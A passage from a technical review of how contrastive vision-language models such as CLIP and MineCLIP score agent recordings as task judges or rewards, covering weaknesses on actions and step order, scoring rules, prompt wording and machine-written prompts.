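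Wybitul and colleagues compared three models. For CLIP, they averaged the embeddings of 32 evenly spaced frames, much as MineCLIP[avg] averages 16. They gave eight frames to ViCLIP, a contrastive model made for video. GPT-4o, a generative model, wrote notes on 16 frames, compared the notes with each description and gave grades.

All three models were good at recognising objects. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse when the sets depended on an object's state, such as a drawer being open or closed, a lamp on or off, or an apple whole or sliced. They did poorly at recognising whether someone had carried out a particular action. GPT-4o did acceptably on actions overall but did poorly on heating and cooling, which take several steps.

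This happened under a fairly generous scoring rule. Wybitul and colleagues turned the similarities for each video into proportions with a softmax. Then, for each description, they subtracted its average over all the videos in the set and divided by its standard deviation. This removes the advantage of a description that matches everything in the kitchen. The adjustment greatly improved the results, so the raw similarities evidently contained large differences unrelated to the right answer. Someone scoring a single new attempt can't make this adjustment because they have no set of videos to compute it from.

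The models also did better on real videos than on simulated ones. None made a mistake on nine real videos of someone picking an object from a cluttered table, but each made at least one on close copies in the simulated home. Minecraft looks even less like ordinary footage, but the dataset has only 53 Minecraft videos, too few for precise conclusions, and Wybitul and colleagues did not test MineCLIP.

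### The right steps in the wrong order

The longer tasks are tested with two kinds of problem set. In "permutation" sets, the videos contain the same steps in different orders. One video might show someone put a fork in the sink, turn on the water and pick the fork up again, while another shows the fork picked up first. In "general" sets, eight videos share some number of opening steps with a base video before they diverge from it.

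On the permutation sets, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o did better, but its scores began to fall after four steps and had dropped by about half at eight.

On the general sets, CLIP's performance did not drop as tasks grew from two steps to eight. Averaging the frames discards their order, so the videos in these sets evidently differ enough in their objects for CLIP to match them without it. A model can therefore look competent on long tasks even if it cannot tell whether the agent did the steps in the right order.

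ViCLIP's failure shows that a model can receive frames in order without using that order, so MineCLIP's attention version, which also receives its frames in sequence, may not use it either. With eight frames each, CLIP did much better than ViCLIP on the general sets, probably because CLIP is the larger model. More frames also helped CLIP on those sets but made little difference for single actions.

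### Verbs, and tests from 2025 and 2026

*InstrAct* (2026) reviews several similar tests that change only the text. Hendricks and Nematzadeh found that image-text models tend to judge verbs by which objects are present. Park and colleagues found that video-text models rely heavily on static cues even when they receive several frames. The Action Dynamics Benchmark plays actions or whole clips backwards, and the VFC method trains models against captions in which only the verb is wrong.

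Most of the newer tests examine generative models. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (Loginova and Ortega Loguinova, 2025) contains 3,739 multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, in four languages. Each question has three wrong answers: the same action in the opposite form ("was opening the door" for "opened the door"), another action from the same video, and one that doesn't occur in it. No model reached 50%, while people scored 93% and guessing would give 25%.

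The choice of wrong answers resembles the comparison between completed, context-only and unrelated clips, but it doesn't quite isolate completion. The wording of the question indicates whether the answer should describe a finished or a continuing action. Someone who asks what a person "did" after tidying the table expects "put the food somewhere", not "was putting". A model can therefore answer wrongly because of grammar, or correctly without checking the video for a finished action.

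*ActionLens* (2026) tested 20 models on 6,701 questions about videos of two people doing different things. Of the 16 models compared on this point, 13 chose the other person's action more often than chance, apparently because they recognised the action but assigned it to the wrong person. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 15 to 33 points in the five models tested, so those models did use it. But on questions about what came before or after, one model did slightly better without the video, perhaps because familiar sequences are easy to guess. Using more than 8 to 16 frames brought little improvement.

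These results show that the weakness also occurs in some non-contrastive models, but not how large it is in MineCLIP, whose scores come from a different kind of output.

### What a wrong detail costs

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far CLIP's similarity score falls when a caption stops being true. They altered the captions of about 22,000 pictures, for example by changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence", shuffling a caption's sentences or replacing its ending with that of another caption. The median similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

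The result shows that a false text can score almost as high as a true one, but 0.009 is not an estimate of how much a missing shearing would lower the score. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the change came after CLIP's 77-token limit, so it could not affect the score. A single wrong word also matters less in a long caption than in "shear a sheep", where the verb is a third of the text. Finally, the test used still pictures and captions with wrong details rather than videos of unfinished actions.

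Whether a difference of 0.009 is small also depends on the scoring rule. It would rarely change the verdict under a fixed threshold on the raw similarity. But a softmax over only the true and false captions, with similarities multiplied by 100, would give the true caption a probability of 71%.

Detecting a planted error is also easier than choosing between real alternatives. Li and colleagues trained scorers on a generative model's internal features. The scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 captions written by a model. A judge might similarly pass a carefully matched test of shearing and still fail to rank 16 clumsy attempts at it.

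### Why an unfinished action can score high

The best-supported explanation is that objects dominate the embedding. The drop from objects to actions in Wybitul and colleagues' results measures this directly for CLIP and ViCLIP. The cause is less certain. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) argue that scenery and objects are easier to align with text than a brief movement because they stay in view from frame to frame. They studied generative models, which often described the setting correctly and then invented an action to suit it.

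Their remedy includes inserting an action clip among unrelated background videos while keeping its caption, so that most of the scenery no longer helps to predict the text. The full training method, which also included new captions, questions and an additional reward, raised average accuracy on a test of motion by 3 points. Because these changes were made together, the gain doesn't show how much of the problem the scenery caused.

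Averaging frames discards their order, so a reversed or badly ordered attempt can score as high as a correct one. This doesn't explain a high score for an agent that never uses the shears, because no frame of that attempt shows the wool coming off.

The training objective supplies another reason. Li and colleagues analysed what a model learns when its wrong captions come at random from other pictures, as most of the mismatched texts in a contrastive batch do. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the best possible score is

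score(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)] + a constant,

where p(y | x) is how often text y accompanies picture x, and p(y) is how often it occurs overall. This measures association, not truth. In their simplified example, each caption has a topic and is either right or wrong, and wrong captions are equally common for every picture. The share of right captions then appears in both p(y | x) and p(y) and cancels out. A true and a false caption on the same topic get the same score.

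If the training instead compares each caption with a copy whose correctness has been switched, the score difference remains. When a share η of the original captions is correct, the correct version scores log(η / (1 − η)) higher than the incorrect one, or 2.2 higher if 90% are correct.

Li and colleagues also tested this with a generative model retrained as a scorer. When trained only against captions of other pictures, the model chose the right caption 99% of the time on that task but scored 55.9% on a preference benchmark, slightly below the model without this training. Training mostly against altered captions of the same picture gave a score of 58.2%. They attribute part of the difference to a shortcut involving length and style, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not isolate its effect.

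The same formula can be used to estimate how loosely timed narration affects MineCLIP's scores. Suppose YouTubers are twice as likely to talk about shearing while they shear as when they only stand in front of the sheep. In the ideal case, the scores of the completed and context-only clips would differ by log 2, or 0.69. With a multiplier of 100, their cosine similarities would differ by only 0.007. If YouTubers talked about shearing equally often at both moments, the difference would be zero.

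This part is an inference. Jiang and colleagues found that speech in the Minecraft videos often doesn't match the picture, but nobody has measured how often narrators name an action before, during and after it. Nobody has retrained MineCLIP with better timing either, to see whether unfinished actions then score lower.

### Why an unfinished action can score low

A clip that shows a sheep but no shearing matches only part of the prompt "shear a sheep", so it should score somewhat lower than a clip of the completed action. The weak results on actions suggest that the difference is often small, but no study has measured it for MineCLIP with the scene held fixed.

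Under DIRECT, a negative prompt that shares the scene, such as "look at a sheep", can lower the context-only clip's score to zero, the same as a clip of an empty beach. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured how often it happens with real clips.

The 0.8-second window can also make a successful attempt score low, because most clips from the attempt miss the shearing and show only the context. CLIP improved on multi-step tasks when it was given more frames, which fits this explanation, though those frames were spread over the whole video.

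The high and low scores reported are therefore compatible, because they often come from different rules or comparisons. The table shows the expected results if the scene raises the similarity a lot and the completed action raises it a little more.

| Scoring rule | Context-only against unrelated | Context-only against completed | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity with a fixed threshold | much higher | slightly lower | false positive, unless the threshold is very strict |
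| DIRECT, unrelated negative prompts | much higher | almost equal | false positive |
| DIRECT, negative prompts that share the scene | higher or equal | clearly lower | false negative, if they also lower the scores of real successes |
| One payment above a threshold (BiMI) | higher if the clip passes, otherwise equal | equal if the clip passes, otherwise lower | depends on where the threshold falls |

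These are predictions from the formulas, and nobody has run all four rules on one set of unrelated, context-only and completed clips. Such a test could use MineCLIP's existing public weights, and the simulator can record whether the wool came off.

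## How the wording of the prompt changes the score

A clip's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the scoring rule. "Shear a sheep", "a sheep without its wool" and "use shears on a sheep in a field" describe roughly the same task, but their embeddings differ, so the same clip gets a different score with each.

### Where text enters an experiment

Some agents receive a text instruction, which affects what they do. The judge compares the recording with a task prompt. Many scoring rules also use negative prompts or a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the task.

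Rewriting the agent's instruction may change how the agent behaves, and therefore which recordings the judge scores. Rewriting the task prompt or the negative prompts and rescoring the old recordings changes only the judgement. When the score is the reward, however, rewriting these prompts also changes the agent's behaviour, because the agent is trained on a different score. An experiment that trains a new agent for each wording shows which wording produces the better agent, but not which one judges recordings more accurately.

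Some experiments change two of these texts at once. In the STEVE-1 evaluation by Lifshitz and colleagues, for example, the goal was both the agent's instruction and the standard for scoring it, so rewording the goal would have changed both.

### Describing the finished state

Baumli and colleagues compared four wordings of a scoring prompt on a simulated Android phone, where the agent had to open a named app by touching the screen. The wordings were "Open [app]", "Open the [app] app", "Screenshot of [app]" and "Screenshot of [app] on Android". The reward was 1 if the softmax probability of the task prompt passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ended at the first reward of 1.

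Agents trained with more descriptive and specific prompt templates actually opened the right app more often. The results appear only as curves, so the difference is hard to quantify. The paper suggests this may be because CLIP learned from captions, which say what a picture shows. "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" could be such a caption, while "open" names an action that a still image can't show.

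The guess is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the verb. The templates also differ in length and detail, and each was used to train separate agents. A template can also raise or lower all the probabilities together, so if the threshold stayed the same, some templates may have done worse only because it was too high or too low for them.

Opening an app is also a favourable case for a prompt that describes the result, because the result fills the screen and stays there. Milking a cow changes only the bucket, and after a successful hunt the cow is gone. "A shorn sheep" would work better, although it would also match a sheep that was already shorn when the agent arrived. MineCLIP learned mostly from narration, which is full of verbs, so a caption-like prompt may not suit it as well as it suits CLIP.

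Some evidence suggests that MineCLIP matches action texts to unfinished actions. To make training data, Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP to search 1,000 recorded episodes for the five clips closest to each of 10,000 short instructions. Many of these clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, and an agent given such a clip as its goal avoided breaking blocks. The researchers fixed this by using the clip eight steps (0.4 seconds) later. They don't report how many clips had the problem, or whether a text such as "a broken block" would have found better ones.

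Rocamonde and colleagues described a finished state in every prompt. They trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, with CLIP's cosine similarity as the only reward. For each pose, one researcher watched 100 attempts and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

| Scoring prompt | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100 |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100 |
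| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100 |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100 |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100 |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64 |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0 |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0 |

The researchers began with the first wordings they tried. Five worked perfectly, so a contrastive score doesn't always need careful wording. For the other three poses, further work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement. The robot may be physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't tell the other two poses from ordinary standing. A robot standing with its arms at its sides already matches most of the description "standing up, with its arms crossed", much as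 an agent facing an unshorn sheep matches most of "shear a sheep".

Changing the images made a large difference even when the prompt stayed the same. On the kneeling task, the success rate was 36% with the simulator's original graphics, 91% with more realistic colours and textures, and 100% when the camera also had a better view. Three smaller CLIP models produced agents that never succeeded at the same task. The wording is therefore only one of several possible causes when a score fails.

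### What a baseline prompt does

Rocamonde and colleagues also tested a second text, a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the task. For all the humanoid tasks, it was "a humanoid robot". The idea is that the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" represents kneeling, and that differences in other directions, such as floor colour, are mostly irrelevant.

Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through b and g, and let proj(s) be the point on L nearest to s. The reward is

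R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖².

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the strength of the correction. It moves the image's point towards the line before the formula measures its distance from the goal. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance splits into two parts:

R = 1 − ½ [‖proj(s) − g‖² + (1 − α)² ‖s − proj(s)‖²].

The first part is the distance along the line, which always counts in full. The second is the distance away from the line, which counts less as α grows. With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line matters, and that position depends only on how much better the image matches the goal prompt than the baseline prompt.

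The sheep example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how this could affect a context-only clip. Suppose the goal prompt is "shear a sheep", the baseline prompt is "a sheep", and the two texts have a similarity of 0.9. A clip of an empty beach has a similarity of 0.20 to both texts, and a clip of an agent facing an unshorn sheep has 0.28 to both. A clip of the shearing has 0.30 to the goal and 0.28 to the baseline.

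| α | Empty beach | Context-only clip | Finished action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.984 |

Finding the sheep raises the score four times as much as shearing it when α = 0, but less than twice as much when α = 0.5. When α = 1, finding the sheep doesn't raise the score, because the beach and the context-only clip match the two texts equally well. A full correction would remove the reward for approaching the sheep along with the false credit for standing near it. Consistent with this, Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

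Their test on kneeling is one of the cleaner experiments on scoring text, because it used a fixed set of images that a researcher had labelled as kneeling or not. They measured agreement with a distance that, for yes-or-no labels, is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the score and the label. The measure needs no threshold, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The baseline prompt brought the scores closer to the labels for all four sizes of CLIP, and it helped the smaller models most.

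However, the baseline correction didn't help the agents learn the three poses that had failed. They did about as well with α = 0.2 as without the correction, and larger values made them worse. The researchers suggest that the largest model may have little to gain from a baseline, or that the gain is too small to show up in a trained agent. They also used only one baseline text for the humanoid, so they didn't test how its wording matters.

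### Differences from the first image

The first image of a recording can also serve as a baseline. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) introduced ZeST, a method that compares changes instead of states. It subtracts the embedding of the first image from that of the current one, subtracts the embedding of a starting description from that of a goal description, and measures how similar the two differences are. The descriptions can be text or images, such as pictures of a closed and an open microwave.

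Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out a version for text. With image embeddings s(t) and s(0), an instruction x and its opposite x₀, the reward is

r(t) = (s(t) − s(0)) · (x − x₀).

If x is "open microwave", x₀ is "close microwave". Multiplying out the brackets gives

r(t) = [s(t) · x − s(t) · x₀] − [s(0) · x − s(0) · x₀].

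Each bracket is the instruction's similarity minus its opposite's, so the reward is how much that difference has grown since the start. Suppose a closed microwave has a similarity of 0.25 to both texts. If the arm moves and both similarities rise to 0.27, the reward is still zero. If the door opens and the similarities become 0.28 for the instruction and 0.25 for its opposite, the reward is 0.03. The subtractions cancel whatever the two texts have in common and anything in the scene that stays the same.

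This makes the rule attractive for context-only clips, but the instruction needs a suitable opposite. "Close microwave" is a slightly awkward opposite because a microwave must be open before it can be closed, so a picture of an open door may match both instructions. Shearing a sheep has no natural opposite. The subtraction also works best with a fixed camera. Cui and colleagues found that their scores changed with the viewpoint and when the robot's arm blocked the view, and a Minecraft agent's whole view changes whenever it turns its head.

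Cui and colleagues found that CLIP did slightly worse than chance overall when the goal was given as text. They had CLIP and other methods rank frames from a simulated kitchen, and counted how many of the top 25 showed the goal. With CLIP, the share was 90.8% when the goal was a picture of the same kitchen, 60.7% for pictures from the internet, 41.9% for drawings and 9.8% for text, compared with 11.4% for frames chosen at random. CLIP did well with text on one of the six tasks, opening a particular door (46% against 5.3% by chance), but was below chance on four others.

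The comparison seems to use cosine similarity between the differences, which worked best for picture goals. In another check, straight-line distance worked better for text, so the result may slightly understate how well CLIP handles text goals. It is still a useful warning, because CLIP clearly could recognise many of these goals when they were given as pictures.

Adeniji and colleagues did not expect such scores to be accurate. When they plotted three of them, including the CLIP version above, over an expert's successful attempts, the scores were noisy and didn't rise smoothly. They therefore used a score only to pretrain the agent, then trained it on a target task with the simulator's reward. Their main score came from R3M, a model trained to predict whether a text explains the change from the first image to the current one.

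One study compared six styles of prompt for a practice phase before the agent learned its task. One style was "Pick up the [object]". Four others paired either relevant or irrelevant verbs with either synonyms for objects in the scene or random nouns, and the last used snippets of Shakespeare. On the later task of picking up a cup, relevant verbs with synonyms worked best, but the differences were small. The study concluded that the method is robust to wording.

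That conclusion is about practice, not about judging task success. The text reward had a weight of only 0.1 in the main experiments, while a reward for reaching unfamiliar states had a weight of 0.9. Without that second reward, practice on Shakespeare worked about as well as practice on relevant instructions. A judge of task success would be useless if it scored recordings as highly against Shakespeare as against "pick up the cup". The agent also received the same text as its instruction during practice, so changing the text changed both its behaviour and the score.

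### Rewording the agent's instruction

Wording has the largest effects in experiments that vary the agent's instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 five instructions and used the simulator's inventory to count the dirt it collected. The table shows averages over ten attempts of 2.5 minutes each.

| Instruction | Dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
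| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| a longer instruction about dirt | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The long instruction "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" brought in almost three times as much dirt as "get dirt" alone. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the gain at 2 times for dirt, 1.6 times for wood and 3.3 times for seeds.) The short instructions came from earlier work or were the first ones the researchers tried. For the long ones, they strung together many terms related to the task, as people do for image generators. The instruction for seeds ends with "run around in circles getting seeds from bushes".

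These instructions are not strict paraphrases, since "gather a ton of dirt" specifies more dirt than "get dirt". Length may also matter, because the long instruction has about 17 tokens and MineCLIP's training texts had at least 16. A long scoring prompt might therefore suit MineCLIP better too, but the amount of dirt collected doesn't test this. If the agent collects more dirt, its recordings should score higher against any reasonable prompt about dirt.

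The choice of verb in the prompt can also matter. Jiang and Lu prompted STEVE-1 with three different verbs before comparing it with their own agent. The table shows how often STEVE-1 killed the right animal with each verb, in percent.

| Verb in the instruction | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 6 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| "combat" | 0 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| "hunt" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

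STEVE-1 never succeeded when told to "hunt", whatever the animal. Jiang and Lu conclude that it can't understand that instruction, and they used "kill" in their main comparison. Its success rates are low even with "kill", perhaps partly because it was built for another simulator and they had to translate its actions.

STEVE-1's trouble with "hunt" doesn't show that MineCLIP can't score a hunt, because the trouble could arise at any of three stages. MineCLIP's text encoder embeds the instruction, a small network converts the result into the embedding of a clip, and the agent tries to produce that clip. Only a fault in the text encoder would also worsen MineCLIP's scores against "hunt a cow".

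Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, from the small network's training data. The agent could still dig holes and collect dirt when told to. So a word's absence from that data isn't enough to explain a complete failure, and the text encoder may still be the cause. Scoring a few recordings of successful hunts against both "kill a cow" and "hunt a cow" would help determine whether it is.

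Adeniji and colleagues also tested the wording of the agent's instructions separately from the scores. After the practice phase, they tried ten similar instructions for putting a phone on its base and kept the one the agent did best with, which improved the later training. A different sentence worked best in each of three training runs, and one of them was "The robot arm grasps the phone and sets it down", so the best wording depended on the particular agent, or partly on luck.

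### Words for the scene

The same milking task has two very different prompts. MineDojo's short name for it is "milk a cow", but Jiang and colleagues computed the reward with "obtain milk from a cow in plains with an empty bucket". Jiang and Lu used the same sentence, which they based on templates supplied with MineDojo. The other tasks have similar prompts, such as "shear a sheep in plains with shears".

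Most of the long prompt is true before the agent does anything, because the agent starts on a plain with an empty bucket and a cow nearby. Only "obtain milk" describes the task. The phrase "an empty bucket" stops being true when the bucket fills with milk. A clip that shows only the scene could therefore gain similarity from the scene words, while a clip of the completed task could lose some of that similarity.

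The effect of the scene words depends on the scoring rule. With a fixed threshold on the raw similarity, any gain from these words brings a failed attempt closer to passing. With DIRECT, most of the gain cancels out if the negative prompts also mention the plain and the bucket, but if only the task prompt mentions them, even a small gain can raise the score a lot.

The opposite is also possible, because an embedding doesn't simply add up the words of a sentence. "In plains with an empty bucket" may help the model interpret "milk", and it makes the prompt longer and so more like the narration in MineCLIP's training data. Overall, the added words could raise or lower the score of a context-only clip.

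Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Jiang and Lu report scores for the short and long prompts on the same clips, and neither group trained agents on both. Agents rewarded with the long prompt learned to milk cows, so the scene words don't prevent learning. But the simulator also gave a separate reward for the milk, which could make up for much of the reward wrongly given near the cow.

The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the behavior of the agents that stared at the sky when hunting chickens, because their scoring prompt included "in plains", and an open plain has a lot of sky above it. However, agents scored with the same prompt did better when MineCLIP was trained on cleaner data, which suggests that the model was the larger cause.

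Averaging over many wordings might make the score depend less on any one of them. To locate an animal on the screen, Jiang and Lu put its name into 85 templates, such as "a photo of many {}.", and average the 85 text embeddings. The same could be done with paraphrases of a whole task, but if every paraphrase mentioned the empty bucket, the averaged prompt would still reward the empty bucket.

### What a fair comparison of wordings needs

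A test of scoring prompts should start with a fixed set of recordings whose outcomes are known from the simulator or from people. If the task is to milk a cow, the set should include completed attempts, attempts that end in front of the cow with an empty bucket, and attempts that never find a cow. If an agent made the recordings, the instruction given to the agent stays the same. The researcher then scores every recording against each wording of the scoring prompt, first with the same negative prompts throughout and then with different ones.

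Each task needs several paraphrases that differ in known ways. "Milk a cow" and "get milk from a cow" differ only in phrasing, while "a bucket full of milk" describes the result and "milk a cow in plains" adds the scene. If a task had only two prompts and they differed in all these ways, it would be impossible to tell which difference changed the score.

The results should report ranking separately from threshold decisions. Suppose that with one wording every success scores 0.30 and every context-only failure 0.28, while with another they score 0.34 and 0.32. Both wordings rank the recordings perfectly, but a threshold of 0.29, ideal for the first wording, accepts every failure under the second. The second wording would therefore have a lower F1 score at that threshold.

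To measure ranking, a researcher can pair every success with every failure and count how often the success scores higher. The researcher should do this separately for failures that reached the cow and failures that didn't, since even a poor wording may handle the second group well. To measure threshold decisions, the researcher should count false positives and false negatives on recordings that weren't used to set the threshold. The results can be reported both with one threshold for all wordings and with a new threshold for each, because someone who rewrites a prompt in practice may or may not have labelled recordings for adjusting the threshold.

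Choosing the best wording also requires fresh recordings to measure its accuracy. With 100 recordings and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 4 points. If ten equally good wordings made independent errors, the best-scoring one would appear about 6 points more accurate than it was. Different wordings tend to misjudge the same recordings, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it grows with the number of wordings tried, and a language model can write hundreds in a minute.

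## Prompts written by language models

A language model can write hundreds of wordings of a task, and a program can test each one on a set of recordings and keep the best. Whether this produces a better judge depends mostly on the criterion used to pick the best wording.

### What a language model can supply

Paraphrasing is the simplest thing to ask of a language model. Adeniji and colleagues asked ChatGPT for household tasks and for 40 synonyms of words such as "bowl". Their prompts included both commands ("move the mug") and statements of completion ("the mug is moved"). People then picked the most relevant verbs.

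A language model can also describe what success looks like, for example "a sheep without wool beside a player holding shears". It can split the task into steps, such as walking up to the sheep and then using the shears. And it can propose negative prompts, such as "look at a sheep".

None of these automatically solves the problem of context-only clips. The first step and most of the description of success above are already true when the agent is standing in front of an unshorn sheep. A negative prompt that describes the scene too well can also lower the scores of real successes.

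Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, used machine-written prompts to reward a simulated car. A small vision-language model writes one text about the present hazard and another about the ideal outcome. With v as CLIP's embedding of the current image, this part of the reward is

r = ½ cos(v, ideal) − ½ cos(v, hazard).

The model writes a new pair of prompts only when the scene looks different enough from recent ones. This saves computation, but the reward can jump when the text changes, even if the car is driving no better. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) limits this by giving the text-writing model ten reference phrases to reuse or adapt, such as "a cyclist is directly ahead on the road". The cars in *DriveMind* beat the alternatives' success rate by more than 4%, but their reward also covered speed, lane position and predicted future images, so the gain can't be credited to the prompts.

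A model that sees the recording can also describe progress that did not happen. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), a vision-language model captioned images of robot tasks, and some captions described a peg as "partially inserted" when it was still lying on the table. The captions echoed the goal less when the prompt requested only observations, not progress. It is therefore safer to have the model write the task prompt before it sees the attempt being judged.

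### The search loop

*STEVE* (2026), which is unrelated to the agent STEVE-1, gives the general form of a prompt search. The aim is to find the prompt p that maximises the average of

S(M(p, x), y),

where x is an input, M(p, x) is the model's output with that prompt, y is the correct answer and S measures how well the two agree. One language model runs the current prompt on some examples. Another compares the outputs with the correct answers and writes a critique, and a third uses the critique to rewrite the prompt. The loop then starts again. For a judge of task success, x is a recording and y is whether the agent succeeded.

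Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, built such a loop for robot tasks. Their judge is a generative model, not a contrastive one, and it takes five frames and an instruction and outputs 1 or 0. For each simulated task, they started with three successful demonstrations and labels showing whether the task was complete at each moment. They cut each demonstration into clips that start at its beginning and end at different moments. Clips that end before the task is complete are useful examples of partial progress.

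In each round, a second model receives the current instruction, a demonstration, the error rates and five misjudged examples. It explains the mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new version only if it improves

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The search consists of ten runs of 100 rounds each and tries up to 1,000 rewrites per task. The table shows the judge's results, in percent, before and after the search.

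| Task | False positives, before | False positives, after | Successes recognised, before | Successes recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |

For the square nut, removing the last 1.4% of false positives made the judge miss four fifths of the successes it had recognised before, yet the objective rose from 0.989 to 1.001. An instruction that made the judge answer 0 every time would score 1.000. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers after finding such an instruction, so they start the search several times.

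The zeros in the table are also less impressive than they look, because they come from the same clips that the program used to choose the instruction, and the many clips from each demonstration overlap heavily.

Some of the chosen instructions don't describe the task. One for closing a box is about whether the robot has lifted the box and whether a green dot is visible on top, and doesn't mention the lid. Another describes a blue stick as red. The researchers suggest that these instructions fit how the judge perceives the scene, but warn that they may stop working if the scene looks different.

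The better evidence comes from agents trained on the judge's verdicts, because the simulator measured their success independently. The new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% in one group of simulated tasks. Agents trained with alternative instructions from repeated searches, including the one about the lifted box, reached similar success rates. A real robot that had to put a lid on a pot had a 20% higher success rate with the new instruction than with the original after about 100 attempts.

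Giving the same instructions to MineCLIP would be risky. Several are longer than its 77-token limit, and many contain rules such as "Ignore intermediate actions". A generative judge may follow that rule, but a contrastive model only turns the words into part of an embedding. The loop would still work with shorter texts and a different set of candidates, but the judge would no longer be zero-shot because labelled attempts at the task would have shaped its prompt.

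### Few direct tests

No published experiment appears to have used MineCLIP to score the same agent recordings against both machine-written and hand-written task prompts. The closest experiments with similar models train agents on the scores, so they measure how useful a prompt is as a reward.

The nearest is *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4V split tasks for a simulated robot arm into steps, and VideoCLIP, a contrastive video-language model, scored the arm's movements against them. For opening a door, the steps were approaching the handle, grasping it, pulling it back and opening the door. The reward is

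r = exp(k · s_max) / (exp(k · s_max) + Σ exp(k · sᵢ)),

where s_max is the clip's highest similarity to any of the steps, the sᵢ are its similarities to descriptions of failure, and k is 1 divided by VideoCLIP's temperature. People supplied the descriptions of failure.

Taking the maximum means an arm hovering near the handle can match "approaches the door's handle" and earn nearly as much as an arm opening the door. This reward may help an agent learn to approach the handle, but it would be a poor measure of success. The researchers instead had GPT-4V judge success from the final image. If it judged the attempt a success, the agent received another 100 points and later trained to imitate that attempt.

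On ten tasks, the full method's average success rate was 5.4 times that of RoboCLIP, the best of the existing methods. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the generated steps, the descriptions of failure, or the imitation. The full method still did better on almost all tasks when they gave the existing methods the same imitation procedure. The generated steps therefore probably helped, but the version without them also had fewer texts to match, and the experiment had no hand-written steps for comparison, so it doesn't show that a language model wrote better steps than a person would have.

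The prompt styles that Adeniji and colleagues compared included a fixed template, "Pick up the [object]", and more varied prompts with verbs and synonyms supplied by ChatGPT. But those prompts only guided a practice phase, and the differences between styles were small.

### Generated text in Minecraft

Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP to pair 10,000 instructions with clips when training the small network that interprets instructions for STEVE-1. People wrote 2,000 of these instructions, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other 8,000.

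The pairing always returns the closest clips, even if no recording shows the action. If GPT-3.5 had proposed "shear a sheep" and no recording showed shearing, the closest clips might just have shown sheep. The network would then have learned to treat standing near a sheep as the goal. STEVE-1's later success shows that the pairs were useful overall, but not how many were correct.

For some tasks in MineDojo, Fan and colleagues had GPT-3 write step-by-step guidance. For "bring a pig into Nether", the first steps are to find a pig and right-click on it with a lead. The next step is "Right-click on the Nether Portal with the lead and pig selected", which is supposed to pull the pig through.

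Fan and colleagues suggested giving these steps to MineCLIP one at a time, so that each would provide the reward for one stage of the task. They didn't test the idea, and their agents didn't use the guidance. The pig example shows two difficulties. First, a click is hard to see in a video. Second, the third step probably wouldn't work, because players enter a portal by walking into it, and a good match between the video and that step's text would not make the plan correct.

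The program would also need a rule for moving to the next step. If MineCLIP wrongly classifies the lead as attached, the program starts rewarding the agent for approaching the portal without the pig. Even if MineCLIP classified each of four steps correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would classify all four correctly only 66% of the time.

STEVE-1 avoided this problem by changing goals after a fixed time. It almost never succeeded when given only the goal of building a tower, but it succeeded half the time when first given the goal of collecting dirt. The researchers chose these steps and gave them to the agent as video clips. The experiment shows that dividing a task can help an agent, but it doesn't test whether MineCLIP can recognise when each part is finished.

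### Descriptions of what things look like

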